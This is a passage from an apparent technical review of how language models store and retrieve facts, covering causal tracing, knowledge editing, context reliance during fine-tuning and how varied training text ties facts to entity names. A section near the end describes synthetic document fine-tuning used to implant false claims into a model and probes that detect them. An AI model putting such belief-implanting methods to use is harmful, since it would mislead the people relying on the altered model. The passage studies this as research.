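Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact, depending on the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" but to layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Both prompts begin with the same words, so the causal mask guarantees the same states at "Tower". The four-layer difference must therefore come from the words after the name, and is little evidence of where the model stores the fact. A prompt beginning "You can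 find the Eiffel Tower" gave layer 12. These are single examples, but they illustrate why a tracing result for one prompt is a poor guide for permanently changing the weights.

### Token position holds up better than layer

The token matters more than the layer for the question of the two routes, and tracing has a better record on tokens than on layers. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to reveal the role of the subject's last token, and that ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. They add that nobody had yet tested this for individual facts, as they had done for layers.

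Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same early site in models that generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. Tracing located it in the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token, though it was weaker and more spread out than in comparable ordinary models. This supports the earlier results because masked diffusion models have no causal mask, so the state at the subject can draw on the whole prompt and there is less reason to expect the subject's own tokens to be special.

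Park and Jo then used MEMIT to write 500 facts at different token positions in two such models, LLaDA and Dream. Edits worked best at the last subject token, still worked well at the first, and worked much less well immediately after the subject. The best layers for editing overlapped with those found by tracing but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by testing them.

Even a successful edit at the expected place is weak evidence that the model normally uses that place. Wang and Veitch (2025) made this point about truthfulness, rather than factual edits, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They took a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads and picked the 16 whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. They then used a simple intervention that shifted each head's output in a fixed direction. It made the model more truthful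 when applied to these 16 heads but mostly did not when applied to random heads, which looked like good evidence that the 16 were special.

The difference largely disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible intervention for each set of heads. Sixteen random heads then often worked as well as the selected ones, and both did nearly as well as fine-tuning all the heads. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and five were as effective on their own. The result may apply less strongly to a single fact about a single subject, because truthfulness is a broad tendency that a change in almost any part of the model may be able to shift. But the same logic applies to facts, because if an optimiser can produce the same behaviour from many places, success at one of them doesn't show that the behaviour was there before.

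Dynamic weight grafting is less exposed to this criticism because it tests the change that fine-tuning has already made at each token, rather than searching for a change that works at a chosen token. Nief and colleagues also ran the complementary test, using the fine-tuned weights everywhere except the two key positions, and the model failed to produce the fact. This is evidence that those positions are necessary, which Wang and Veitch describe as a much higher standard than a successful edit. But it concerns how a fine-tuned model retrieves a fact, and doesn't establish that a new edit at the same position would work best.

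### Restricting fine-tuning to the lookup layers

The most direct reply to Hase and colleagues is that they tested the wrong kind of localization. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods such as causal tracing, which find components that affect the output, from methods that identify what each stage of recall does. It confirmed the doubts about the first kind, because editing the components those methods selected often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Fine-tuning only the MLPs that enrich the subject's representation worked better.

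Their main test used athletes and their sports, in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. To choose layers, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's hidden states, and picked the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then trained the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, using a single wording ("Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of") and penalising changes to other facts and to general text.

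When the question changed to multiple choice, only the edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully. Their accuracy was more than 40% higher than that of the alternatives, including fine-tuning the whole model. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they compared these edits with edits to randomly chosen MLPs, the kind of control needed given Wang and Veitch's results. On CounterFact, Guo and colleagues had to find the lookup layers by another method, but edits to those layers again did best on multiple-choice questions and rewordings, and caused slightly fewer unwanted changes to similar facts.

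After edits guided by causal tracing, probes in the early layers could still identify the athlete's original sport almost every time. The old fact was still there, and the model had learned to give a different answer in later layers. Fine-tuning the whole model also left more of the original sport in the early layers than editing the lookup layers did. When Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, the models recovered up to 63% of the original answers for the other half if the edits had been guided by tracing, and about 20% if the edits had been made to the lookup layers.

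This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning on one wording tends to change the answer late and leave the subject's representation mostly intact. The film experiments used up to ten wordings for each fact, and the variety of the training text can affect where a fact is stored. Guo and colleagues restricted training to certain layers, not to certain tokens. The lookup MLPs act on every token in the prompt, so they could in principle add the new sport at a token after the athlete's name.

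The advantage also depended on the edit. When the edit moved every athlete in one sport to golf, most ways of choosing the components worked about equally well. A model can make that edit with a general rule that replaces one sport with another, without changing what it represents about each athlete.

These results are compatible with what Hase and colleagues found. Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers per model and used it for all the athletes, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing could identify the best layer for each fact. Knowing which stage of recall to change may help an edit carry over to new questions, even if tracing individual facts does not.

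## Why next-token training ties a fact to the text before it

Guo and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning may change only the later stages of recall. The training loss helps explain why, because it is equally low whether the model ties a fact to the subject or to the surrounding text.

### What the loss rewards

For a text of T tokens, fine-tuning minimises

L = −(1/(T−1)) Σ log P(x(t+1) | x(1), …, x(t))

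where the sum covers every position t from 1 to T−1. A term is small when the model gives the right next token a high probability, given all the text before it. No term depends on which earlier tokens the model used, or on where in the network it combined them.

A model trained on the invented sentence "Mara Lindqvist was born in Tromsø, studied geology at Uppsala and works for a mining company" can learn to predict "Uppsala" from at least three cues.

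| Cue | What the model learns | Result for "Mara Lindqvist's university is" |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | Mara Lindqvist studied at Uppsala | Can succeed |
| An earlier attribute | Someone born in Tromsø studied at Uppsala | Fails, because the prompt doesn't mention Tromsø |
| The template | "Uppsala" follows "studied geology at" | Fails, because the wording is different |

Any of these cues can bring the loss on "Uppsala" close to zero if no other training text contradicts it. A second person who was born in Tromsø but studied in Oslo would make the birthplace a poor cue, but without such an example, the loss doesn't penalize using it. Even if the model uses the name, it can store the fact in the entity's representation or tie it to the prompt that taught it.

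More text of the same kind doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) gives an example in which a model must write out a path through a graph, from a start node with many outgoing edges. Once the training text reveals the first step, the model can predict the later nodes by following the edges instead of planning ahead, even with unlimited data. It then no longer gets the supervision it needs to learn the first step, which does require planning.

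### Recall falls for facts later in a text

The later a fact appears in a document, the more text the model can use to predict it. In *Where is the answer?*, Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on short Wikipedia articles about films, along with questions and answers about some of them. They moved the first sentence of every article to a later position, trained a separate model for each position, and asked questions about that sentence. The later the sentence appeared, the lower the accuracy.

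All the models had memorised the articles almost perfectly. Their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text and is 1 at best, was about 1.00. But when the models had to predict the moved sentence without the text that had preceded it in training, perplexity was higher the later the sentence had appeared in the article, because the models had learned it partly as a continuation of the sentences before it.

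Saito and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing some input tokens with random ones during training, so the model could not depend on any particular earlier token. On the original articles, this raised average exact-match accuracy from 14.9% to 30.4%.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this dependence context reliance in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*. They edited Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with texts from AKEW, a benchmark of 975 short counterfactual passages with questions ordered by where the answer appears. The editing methods were fine-tuning one MLP layer, LoRA, and a variant of LoRA. For facts after the sixth, the models' answers had up to 56.0% less word overlap with the correct answers (ROUGE) than for the first fact, and up to 38.3% less similarity in meaning (BERT score).

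They then put the original preceding text back in front of each question, after checking that it didn't contain the answer. The probability of the correct answer had dropped sharply for later facts, but now it almost recovered. So the edited models had evidently learned much of what they failed to recall without that text.

Some of the recovery may have other causes. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that later parts of such passages are easier to predict even before the model has learned anything from the edit, because the earlier parts make them plausible. This would make the loss on later facts misleadingly low during training. Some test prompts also give only a surname. After an edit about the actress Blanchette Brunoy, the LoRA model continued "Brunoy gained recognition for" as if Brunoy were a place. Restoring the earlier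 text would also identify her.

Missing names can't explain every failure. One passage gives Kalevi Kull's birth date as May 16, 1952, and then cites his birth certificate as the source for his parents' names. When Zhou and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model when Kalevi Kull was born, its answer began with the words about the birth certificate and never gave the date.

Simple remedies did not remove the decline. Training on one sentence at a time helped slightly with later facts but made earlier ones worse, perhaps because it left pronouns such as "he" without a referent. Neither paraphrasing the passages nor increasing the number of training steps from 10 to 30 helped. The effect of model size is unclear. The decline was steeper in larger Qwen models, whereas Saito and colleagues found that larger Llama models depended less on the preceding sentences.

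### How one training step can split a fact between two tokens

Zhou and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can produce context reliance in a simplified transformer with one attention layer. Nearly all the attention goes to two earlier tokens, one relevant to the fact (p) and one that is only context (q). In the biography, p could stand for Mara Lindqvist and q for Tromsø.

Let δ be the attention on q divided by the attention on p, r the strength of p's existing association with an old answer, and η the learning rate. After one training step, the model's scores for the two answers are approximately:

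| Prompt | New answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contains p and q | η | r/√(1+δ²) |
| Contains p only | η/√(1+δ²) | r |

The update strengthens the link from both p and q to the new answer, so removing q weakens support for that answer. Removing q also strengthens support for the old answer, because q was diluting p's association with it. If the two tokens receive equal attention, with r = 0.71 and η = 0.8, the new answer scores 0.80 and the old answer 0.50 when both tokens are present. With p alone, the new answer scores 0.57 and the old answer 0.71.

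The attention weights barely change in this step, and most of the learning happens in the matrix that turns the collected information into an answer. This resembles what Nief and colleagues found at the last token in fine-tuned models.

Zhou and colleagues describe context reliance as an inherent consequence of gradient-based training, but the proof shows only that it can arise. The proof assumes a learning rate between 1/(1+δ²) and 1, and by the same formulas, a rate above 1 would let the new answer become the top answer without q. The simplified model also has no later layer that could read an enriched subject state, so we can't tell from it which route a deeper transformer would tend to use.

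### Training the model to need less context

Their remedy, COIN, adds two terms to the usual loss:

L(COIN) = L + α L(align) + β L(cons)

The alignment term penalises the KL divergence between the model's prediction from the full preceding text and its prediction from only the last k tokens. Zhou and colleagues set k to 5 for instruction-tuned models and 10 for base models. The consistency term penalises weight changes that would alter the edited layer's output on ordinary Wikipedia text.

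COIN reduced the average drop in ROUGE between the first and last facts from 41.8% to 22.9%. The table gives overall ROUGE F1 scores for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. UnKEBench is a second collection of counterfactual passages.

| Training | AKEW, sentence completion | AKEW, questions | UnKEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 17.6 | 36.7 | 17.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.8 | 42.8 | 36.0 |
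| COIN without the alignment term | 51.8 | 45.0 | 40.7 |
| COIN | 60.2 | 47.0 | 44.5 |

The alignment term accounts for the whole gain on sentence completion and about half of it on the other two tests, but it doesn't specifically tie the fact to the subject. In the biography, the last five tokens before "Uppsala" would probably not include "Mara Lindqvist", so the term would reward the model for predicting Uppsala from "studied geology at". That removes the dependence on Tromsø but may strengthen the dependence on the template. After 256 edits with COIN, the model kept its scores on GLUE, a benchmark of general language tasks, but GLUE doesn't test whether the model now predicts Uppsala for other geologists too.

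There is also little evidence that COIN makes a fact usable as a step in reasoning. It raised the score on MQUAKE's multi-hop questions to 75.9%, from 71.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, but this score counts an answer as correct if the model finds it more probable than the old one. The ordinary fine-tuned model produced exactly the right answer 5.6% of the time.

### How errors reach the name

For a fact to become part of the subject's state, training has to change what the model computes at the name. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied how this becomes possible by training a 44-million-parameter transformer from scratch on synthetic biographies of 64,000 people. Each biography gave six attributes in random order, one per sentence, and every sentence repeated the person's name. They tested the model on each person with sentence templates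 it had not seen for that person.

The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each attribute value was. Its performance then plateaued at the level achievable from these frequencies alone. After the plateau, it learned who had which attributes. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to how error signals travel backwards through attention during training. An attention head adds Σ α(j) V h(j) to the final token's state, where α(j) is the attention weight on token j, h(j) is that token's state and V is a matrix. If g is the error signal at the final token, token j receives α(j) Vᵀg through this sum. When the attention weight on the name is close to zero, the layers that process the name get almost no signal about how to improve the answer.

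To test this, they saved attention patterns from one model at different points in its training and imposed them on a second model as it trained from scratch. The second model had no plateau when it used patterns from after the first model's plateau. It learned more slowly with patterns from very early in training than with patterns from an untrained model, probably because the first model initially attended to the words for the attribute type and neglected the name. Attention to the name rose during the plateau, which also fits the explanation.

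The order of attributes and the wording varied across the biographies, which made shortcuts less useful. The experiment therefore shows how a model comes to store facts at the name when the training text, unlike a single fixed passage, favours doing so.

### Adding new people to a trained model

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the trained model on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, when it had still learned very little about the new ones. It eventually learned about the new people, but much more slowly than it forgot the original ones. Adding more new people made the damage worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial drop.

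The attention patterns changed very little throughout. A small network with no attention, trained to match keys with values, also forgot old pairs quickly when it learned new ones. Both results suggest that fine-tuning mainly disturbed the associations in the MLPs and left intact the circuits that find the name. But they do not establish at which tokens the altered MLPs produced the new facts.

By contrast, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) found in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* that training replaced most of the connections in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's recall circuits within the first epoch (one pass through the training text). But they trained only the query and value matrices in the attention layers, so the model had to learn through attention. Their results also show that a lower loss doesn't always mean better recall. When they trained the model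 for 100 epochs on Wikipedia articles, its loss fell and then levelled off, while its score on questions about the articles peaked at 37–38% in epochs 3–5 and later settled at 20–23%.

### Why a pretrained model may still take the shorter path

A pretrained model already attends to names when it recalls facts, so an error at "Uppsala" can reach "Lindqvist" from the first training step, without going through the plateau again. But the error also reaches every other token the model attends to, including "Tromsø" and "geology", and it reaches the upper layers at the final token through the residual stream, without passing through attention. Training adjusts the weights along all these paths at once, and once some combination of changes predicts the text well, little error remains to move the fact to the name.

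Some evidence suggests that later layers do adapt first. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining several models, up to 1.3 billion parameters, on invented biographies and tracked the circuit of connections that mattered for recall. Attribute extraction developed first, in the middle and later layers. They conclude that the lower layers then enriched the subject's representation, although they infer this mainly from recall improving after the circuit's structure had settled. If they are right, a short fine-tuning run might end before much enrichment takes place.

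In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) show that a large pretrained model can learn in this shallow way. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on plain statements of invented facts, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", with ten templates per fact. The model answered 100% of direct questions correctly, but only 58.2% of multiple-choice questions and 38.8% of two-hop questions. It also gave "Copperton" similar probabilities after "is" and "is not", as though it had learned mainly that the words occur together.

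Zhang and colleagues then reset the fine-tuned weights to their original values, layer by layer. Accuracy on direct questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, whereas multiple-choice accuracy depended on changes in the lowest third. When they trained the model on text that conveyed the same facts indirectly, changes in the lowest third mattered for both kinds of question, and two-hop accuracy rose to 92.5%. This is consistent with facts entering the computation early enough for later layers to use them, although resetting whole layers doesn't show which tokens were involved.

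How well a model retrieves a new fact also depends on what it learned earlier. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that models trained identically on the same facts retrieved them differently, depending on which forms of question they had been trained on beforehand. Even a little training on a form helped a model retrieve facts it had never seen in that form. Some failures on a new kind of question may therefore be failures to retrieve a fact that training has stored.

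## How varied training text attaches a fact to the entity's name

A single sentence about Mara Lindqvist gives a model several cues for "Uppsala". If a second document words the facts differently and gives her university before her birthplace, her name is the only cue for "Uppsala" that appears in both. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on invented biographies to test whether this variety changes how a model stores facts.

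### One biography per person

They invented 100,000 people, each with a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer, and work city, which was always where the employer had its headquarters. In the basic version, each person had a single biography of six sentences, one for each attribute in that order. Each sentence came from a pool of about 50 templates. The first sentence used the full name, and the rest used pronouns.

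Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters on these biographies alone, repeating each one 540 times. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half. The training data had included the second group's biographies, but no questions about them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

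The model had memorised the biographies, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. But it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second group. More than half of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name in the biographies, and it got only 33% of those right. A model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes over the text, did no better, and trying a wide range of fine-tuning settings didn't help either. Full fine-tuning taught the model nearly all the answers for the first group, so the question format wasn't the obstacle.

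### Rewording, reordering and repeating the name

Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the biographies but kept the facts the same. The middle column below comes from a probe, explained in the next part, that tests whether the model can predict the employer before the text mentions any attribute.

| Biographies of each person | Employer predicted before any attribute | Questions about held-out people |
|---|---|---|
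| One | About 2% | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order | 5.5% | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 99.9% | 96.6% |

Changing the sentence order helped more than changing the wording, and doing both nearly solved the problem. The text has to vary for each person, not just between people. Accuracy fell to 4.4% when each person had only one biography, with its sentences in a random order. Translating biographies into French, which also varies the wording, raised accuracy to about 40%.

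Repeating the full name in every sentence also helped. With five wordings and a fixed sentence order, it raised the probe's accuracy for the employer from 5.5% to 98.1%, probably because the name was then close to every attribute. Accuracy for the city of work was only 58.8%. The employer determines that city and always came just before it, so the model could still predict the city from the employer. Shuffling the sentences raised accuracy for the city to 99.8%.

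### What the two probes measure

For the first probe, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the trained model, apart from a small correction to its token embeddings, and ran it on the biographies. They trained linear classifiers to predict all six attributes from the last layer's hidden state at six positions, each just before one of the attributes. If a classifier can identify Anya's employer at the first position, the model must have obtained it from her name and the few words after it. If it succeeds only at the end, the model may instead have learned that someone with her birthday and university works for Meta.

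With one biography per person, accuracy for the employer stayed near 2% until the position just before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. With five shuffled rewordings, accuracy for every attribute was close to 100% from the first position. (In a shuffled biography, the employer is itself the first attribute one time in six, so a small part of the score is free.)

The second probe gives the model only the full name, without the biography, between a start marker and an end marker. A classifier then predicts the attributes from the last layer's state at the end marker. The classifier's accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions across all versions of the training text.

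This is strong evidence that varied text makes the name a sufficient cue, but weaker evidence for the subject-token route. Both probes use the last layer, and no later token can attend to that layer's output. In the second probe, the end marker could also collect the attributes from the name, much as the last token of a question does. However, the classifier could find a person's employer just before their birth date, where the model doesn't need it. This favours the subject-token route, because it is expected if the name brings up all of a person's attributes at once. But Allen-Zhu and Li did not intervene on the name's hidden states, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses them to answer questions.

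Some shortcuts also remain when most of the text is varied. In one version, the sentences came in three pairs with a fixed order inside each pair. For example, the university always came before the major. The model then predicted the second attribute in a pair much better once it had seen the first. More biographies per person reduced this dependence but did not remove it.

### Help from well-documented people

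Real training text contains thousands of documents about some people and only one about others. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five shuffled rewordings each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these "celebrities". Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Probing showed that the model now encoded the original people's attributes closer to their names too.

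So a model can learn a general habit of tying biographical facts to names and apply it to people whose own text doesn't require it. Adding ordinary books and Wikipedia text instead of celebrity biographies did not produce this habit, and the benefit was smaller when the two groups' biographies had different formats.

Zucchet and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The plateau during which their model learned to attend to names was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. The model could then reuse the attention patterns it had learned from the frequent people for everyone else. It also knew more at the end of training when it trained on a subset of people first and then on everyone. Zucchet and colleagues suggest the effect may have been larger for Allen-Zhu and Li because the less-documented people in that study each had a single, repeated biography.

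A pretrained model has already seen well-known people described in many different ways, so it might be expected to need less varied text about a new entity than a model trained from scratch. It is unclear how far this applies to fine-tuning, where all the new text may be about one entity and in one style.

### A theory with one layer

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) proves a version of the link between rewordings and question accuracy. The model has one attention layer and one MLP, with no information about token positions. Each training sentence contains some irrelevant context, a subject, a phrase for the relation and an answer. Every subject, phrase and answer is a single token, and their vectors are all orthogonal to one another. All the phrases express the same relation, as "was born in" and "hails from" do.

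Let M be the total number of such phrases, K the number that the training text uses for each frequent fact, and n the number of facts that fine-tuning covers with questions. A question consists of a subject and a marker for the question format. Given suitable learning rates and a large enough network, Xu and Chen prove that the model first learns the training text almost as well as possible. If n is also at least some constant times M, its error rate on facts without a fine-tuning question is then at most

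M exp(−nK² / (2M²)).

If nK/M is below some constant, the error can stay above a fixed level however well the model has memorised the sentences.

The proof's formulas suggest why. In the training sentences, a relation phrase follows the subject, so the model at first responds to a question by predicting one of that subject's phrases. Fine-tuning lowers the scores of these phrases whenever the question marker is present, so the answer scores highest. Each fine-tuning question lowers the scores of about K phrases. Once the questions have covered all M phrases, the model can also answer questions about subjects that did not appear in fine-tuning.

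Suppose there are 50 phrases in total and 5,000 fine-tuning questions. Ignoring the theorem's unspecified constants, the bound on the error rate is 18.4 for K = 1, 0.92 for K = 2 and 0.006 for K = 3. The bound for K = 1 guarantees nothing, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. With 100 phrases in total, K = 3 guarantees nothing either. Using several phrases for each fact therefore helps, but having more phrases across the whole training text makes the task harder. Low-rank fine-tuning, such as LoRA, needs many more questions for the same guarantee, because n must grow with M².

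In the theory, as in the simplified transformer of Zhou and colleagues, no later layer can read the subject's state, yet training on rewordings still improves the answers. Better accuracy after rewording therefore doesn't by itself show that a fact has moved into the subject's representation, an implication Xu and Chen don't discuss.

GPT-2 experiments on artificial data matched the predicted trends for K, n and M. Accuracy also rose with K and n when GPT-2 was trained from scratch on real films and their directors. The test on a pretrained model is less convincing because it used Wikipedia page views as a crude substitute for the number of wordings. Llama 3.2 1B correctly answered 26.4% of questions about capitals after fine-tuning on frequently viewed places and 20.9% after fine-tuning on rarely viewed ones.

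### Kinds of variety

"Diverse training text" can mean several things, and each removes a different cue.

| What varies | Example | Cue that becomes less reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "studied geology at" or "has a degree from" | The exact words before the answer |
| Order | University before or after birthplace | Facts stated earlier in the text |
| Name form | "Mara Lindqvist" or "Dr Lindqvist" | One spelling of the name |
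| Document type | A CV, a news report or an alumni page | The style and usual contents of one kind of text |
| Question format | "Where did Mara Lindqvist study?" | The form of a statement |
| Stated implications | "As a student, she lived in Sweden" | The university's name as the only thing to predict |

Repeating the full name is different from varying it. It brings the name closer to each fact but makes no cue less reliable.

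The experiments on order agree. Zucchet and colleagues varied sentence order and the number of templates separately and found that random order was crucial, though the model also needed some variety in wording. The importance of order may explain why, as described earlier, paraphrasing whole passages did not help models recall the facts near the end, since a paraphrase usually keeps the facts in the same order.

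Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, separated two kinds of variety in a much smaller setting. They placed 100 facts, each a pair of tokens, in strings of filler tokens drawn from ten templates. The templates differed in the statistics of the filler, in the positions of the two fact tokens, or in both. Each fact appeared in 10% to 90% of the templates, but about equally often overall. The test placed each fact in templates where it had never appeared.

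When the positions varied between templates, the models failed the test on most facts that had appeared in only one or two templates, and longer training did not help. The same models recalled those facts almost perfectly in the templates they had trained on. When the positions were fixed, low variety only delayed learning, apparently because the model could use the position to find the fact.

After 3,000 training steps, an intermediate level of variety gave the best results, and the most varied text caught up only later. A short fine-tuning run might therefore do worse with very varied text than with moderately varied text. However, Behnia and colleagues used a four-layer model with no prior knowledge, so the step counts mean little for large pretrained models.

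They also looked for the part of the network responsible for the failure. Retraining only the output layer on varied text did not repair a model trained on uniform text. Factual recall recovered when they supplied a well-trained model's output layer together with either its token embeddings or its attention patterns. The failure therefore involved both how the model represented its input and how it turned that representation into an answer.

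Varied text doesn't help much if the model can predict a missing part of the answer from the rest of it. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their experiment with a model that, like BERT, had no causal mask and learned by filling in masked words. It could answer questions about birth dates and majors, but it did badly on most other attributes even when trained on the most varied biographies. When one word of "Bellevue, WA" is masked, the other word is a better cue than the person's name.

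### Paraphrases and questions in pretrained models

In pretrained models, a few paraphrases seem to bring most of the benefit for direct questions. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on facts about companies, with zero to five paraphrases of each. Accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases and began to level off at about three.

More paraphrases can also raise a score by giving the fact more triggers. *User as Engram* (2026) stores personal facts as small edits, each tied to one phrasing. An edit under one phrasing worked for half of the 20 rewordings tested, including four out of five for a fact about the user's doctor but one out of five for a favourite spice. It worked when the rewording ended in the same tokens as the original. Writing each fact under all five rewordings raised the score to 100%, but the test then used phrasings that the edits already contained, so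 the edits could score this well without changing the entity's representation.

The film experiments by Nief and colleagues are another reason for caution. The last-token route remained strong in some pretrained models even though the training text varied the wording of each fact.

Training on questions alongside statements may have a larger effect than adding more statements. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model trained on biographies of everyone and questions about one group of people correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about a second group, even with only one biography per person. But questions made up 80% of that training mix, far more than in ordinary text.

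*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern when fine-tuning three pretrained models of roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each model learned about 10,000 invented people from biographies that gave facts in a fixed order, and was trained on questions about half of them. Mixing the questions with the biographies raised accuracy on questions about the other half by more than 38 percentage points, compared with training on the biographies first and the questions afterwards. The models stored the biographies equally well with both methods.

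To explain the gap, they compared the hidden state that produced an attribute in the biography with the state that produced the answer to the matching question. Recall mostly failed when the similarity between the two states was below a threshold. For one attribute in the Llama model, the similarity was above this threshold for 76% of people after mixed training and 20% after two-stage training. The mixed model also predicted attributes in the biographies mainly from the subject and relation words, while the two-stage model depended on all of the preceding text.

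This is probably the closest match in pretrained models to Allen-Zhu and Li's result, because the same people and biographies led to different cues. The comparison used states near the top of the network (layer 26 in Llama), which suggest that the model identifies the same fact in both formats but do not show whether it retrieved the fact at the name or only just before the answer.

Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that adding variety during fine-tuning is often too late. Results from work on pretrained models are somewhat more hopeful. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) first made models memorise 100 facts for each of five relations, then trained them further on some of those facts. The models could then retrieve facts in response to prompts they had not seen, and a wider range of training prompts improved the results. The second stage seems to have taught the models to retrieve facts they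 had already memorised. However, the facts were few and simple, and did not appear in the middle of a long biography.

### Synthetic documents

The largest experiments with varied text use synthetic document fine-tuning. In this method, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents that treat a claim as true, and researchers train another model on them as if they were ordinary text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to teach Llama 3.3 70B false claims, one at a time, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens and mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages.

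They tested 24 claims of varying plausibility on tasks where the claim mattered only indirectly. For the claim about cakes, the model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Its answers usually fitted the false version, except for the most implausible claims. The model also maintained most of the claims through a four-turn debate in which another model argued against them.

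The most informative test of variety kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. At the lowest setting, the documents were paraphrases of one description of the claim. These paraphrases worked about as well as the varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on the indirect tasks. Direct questions are therefore a poor measure of what document variety adds, which fits the early levelling-off in *Knowledge-Instruct*.

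In this test, the range of document types and the range of stated consequences changed together. The description behind each claim ran to several paragraphs and included background and likely consequences. Generating text from many different prompts gives more chances to state those consequences, and a synthetic article about bakery safety may nearly answer a later test question. Some of the gain may therefore come from the stated consequences rather than from document type. Chat transcripts worked as well as documents when the model trained on both sides of the conversation, so the document format doesn't seem essential.

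The models began to adopt the claims with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using new ones throughout. For one implausible claim about a programming comment, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 while keeping the amount of training the same lowered the share of answers that matched the claim from 80% to 50%.

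Slocum and colleagues also tried AlphaEdit, which did much worse on the indirect tasks than training on the documents. This is weak evidence about where an edit should go, because they had to break each description into single-sentence edits, which AlphaEdit was not designed for, while the documents supplied about 20 million tokens of training text.

The study's probes do not settle the location either, because they read the hidden state at the end of a statement and not at the subject's tokens. They predicted whether the model represented the statement as true, and in most cases they classified the implanted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained in a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, still detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones.

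Models may also succeed on indirect tasks partly because training tilts them towards the topic in general. Without the added web pages and a special marker at the start of each synthetic document, the models tended to bring up the new claim in response to unrelated questions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found a bias towards the implanted information in the hidden states of models trained this way. Using fewer documents or mixing in more unrelated text reduced this bias. A model that favours 450°F whenever a prompt involves baking could pass many indirect tests even if training changed nothing specific to cakes.

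Varied documents seem to matter less when the model doesn't need to learn the claim from them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models with each claim in the prompt, followed by its documents. These models accepted claims in their prompts more readily than the original model did, but abandoned them more often when repeatedly challenged than models given ordinary synthetic-document training. The comparison isn't exact, because the ordinary method used 10,000 documents per claim and the new one used 200 to 500.

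### Names the training text never used

The experiments that most clearly link varied training text to the entity's name did not test other names for the same entity. Allen-Zhu and Li used the full name in every question, and Zucchet and colleagues used it in every sentence. In Xu and Chen's theory, each subject is a single token that shares nothing with any other, so an alias would be a different subject.

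Allen-Zhu and Li could have tested whether the attributes depended on the exact sequence of three names by asking the model about "Anya Forger", without the middle name. The names combined 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 surnames, so about 78% of the 100,000 people should have had a combination of first name and surname that nobody else shared. Testing a complete alias, such as a stage name, would require some text that introduces it. A clean test would introduce the alias and state the fact in separate documents.

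Evidence about varied names in ordinary training text is mostly observational. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked whether pretraining text named an entity or used a description, such as "the 47th president" for Donald Trump, and its results suggest that the form of the mention affects how well a model learns a fact. But for facts that appeared between one and ten times, the text in every relevant training step named both the subject and the answer, whether or not the model learned the fact, so the form of the mention can't explain why the model failed to learn some of them.

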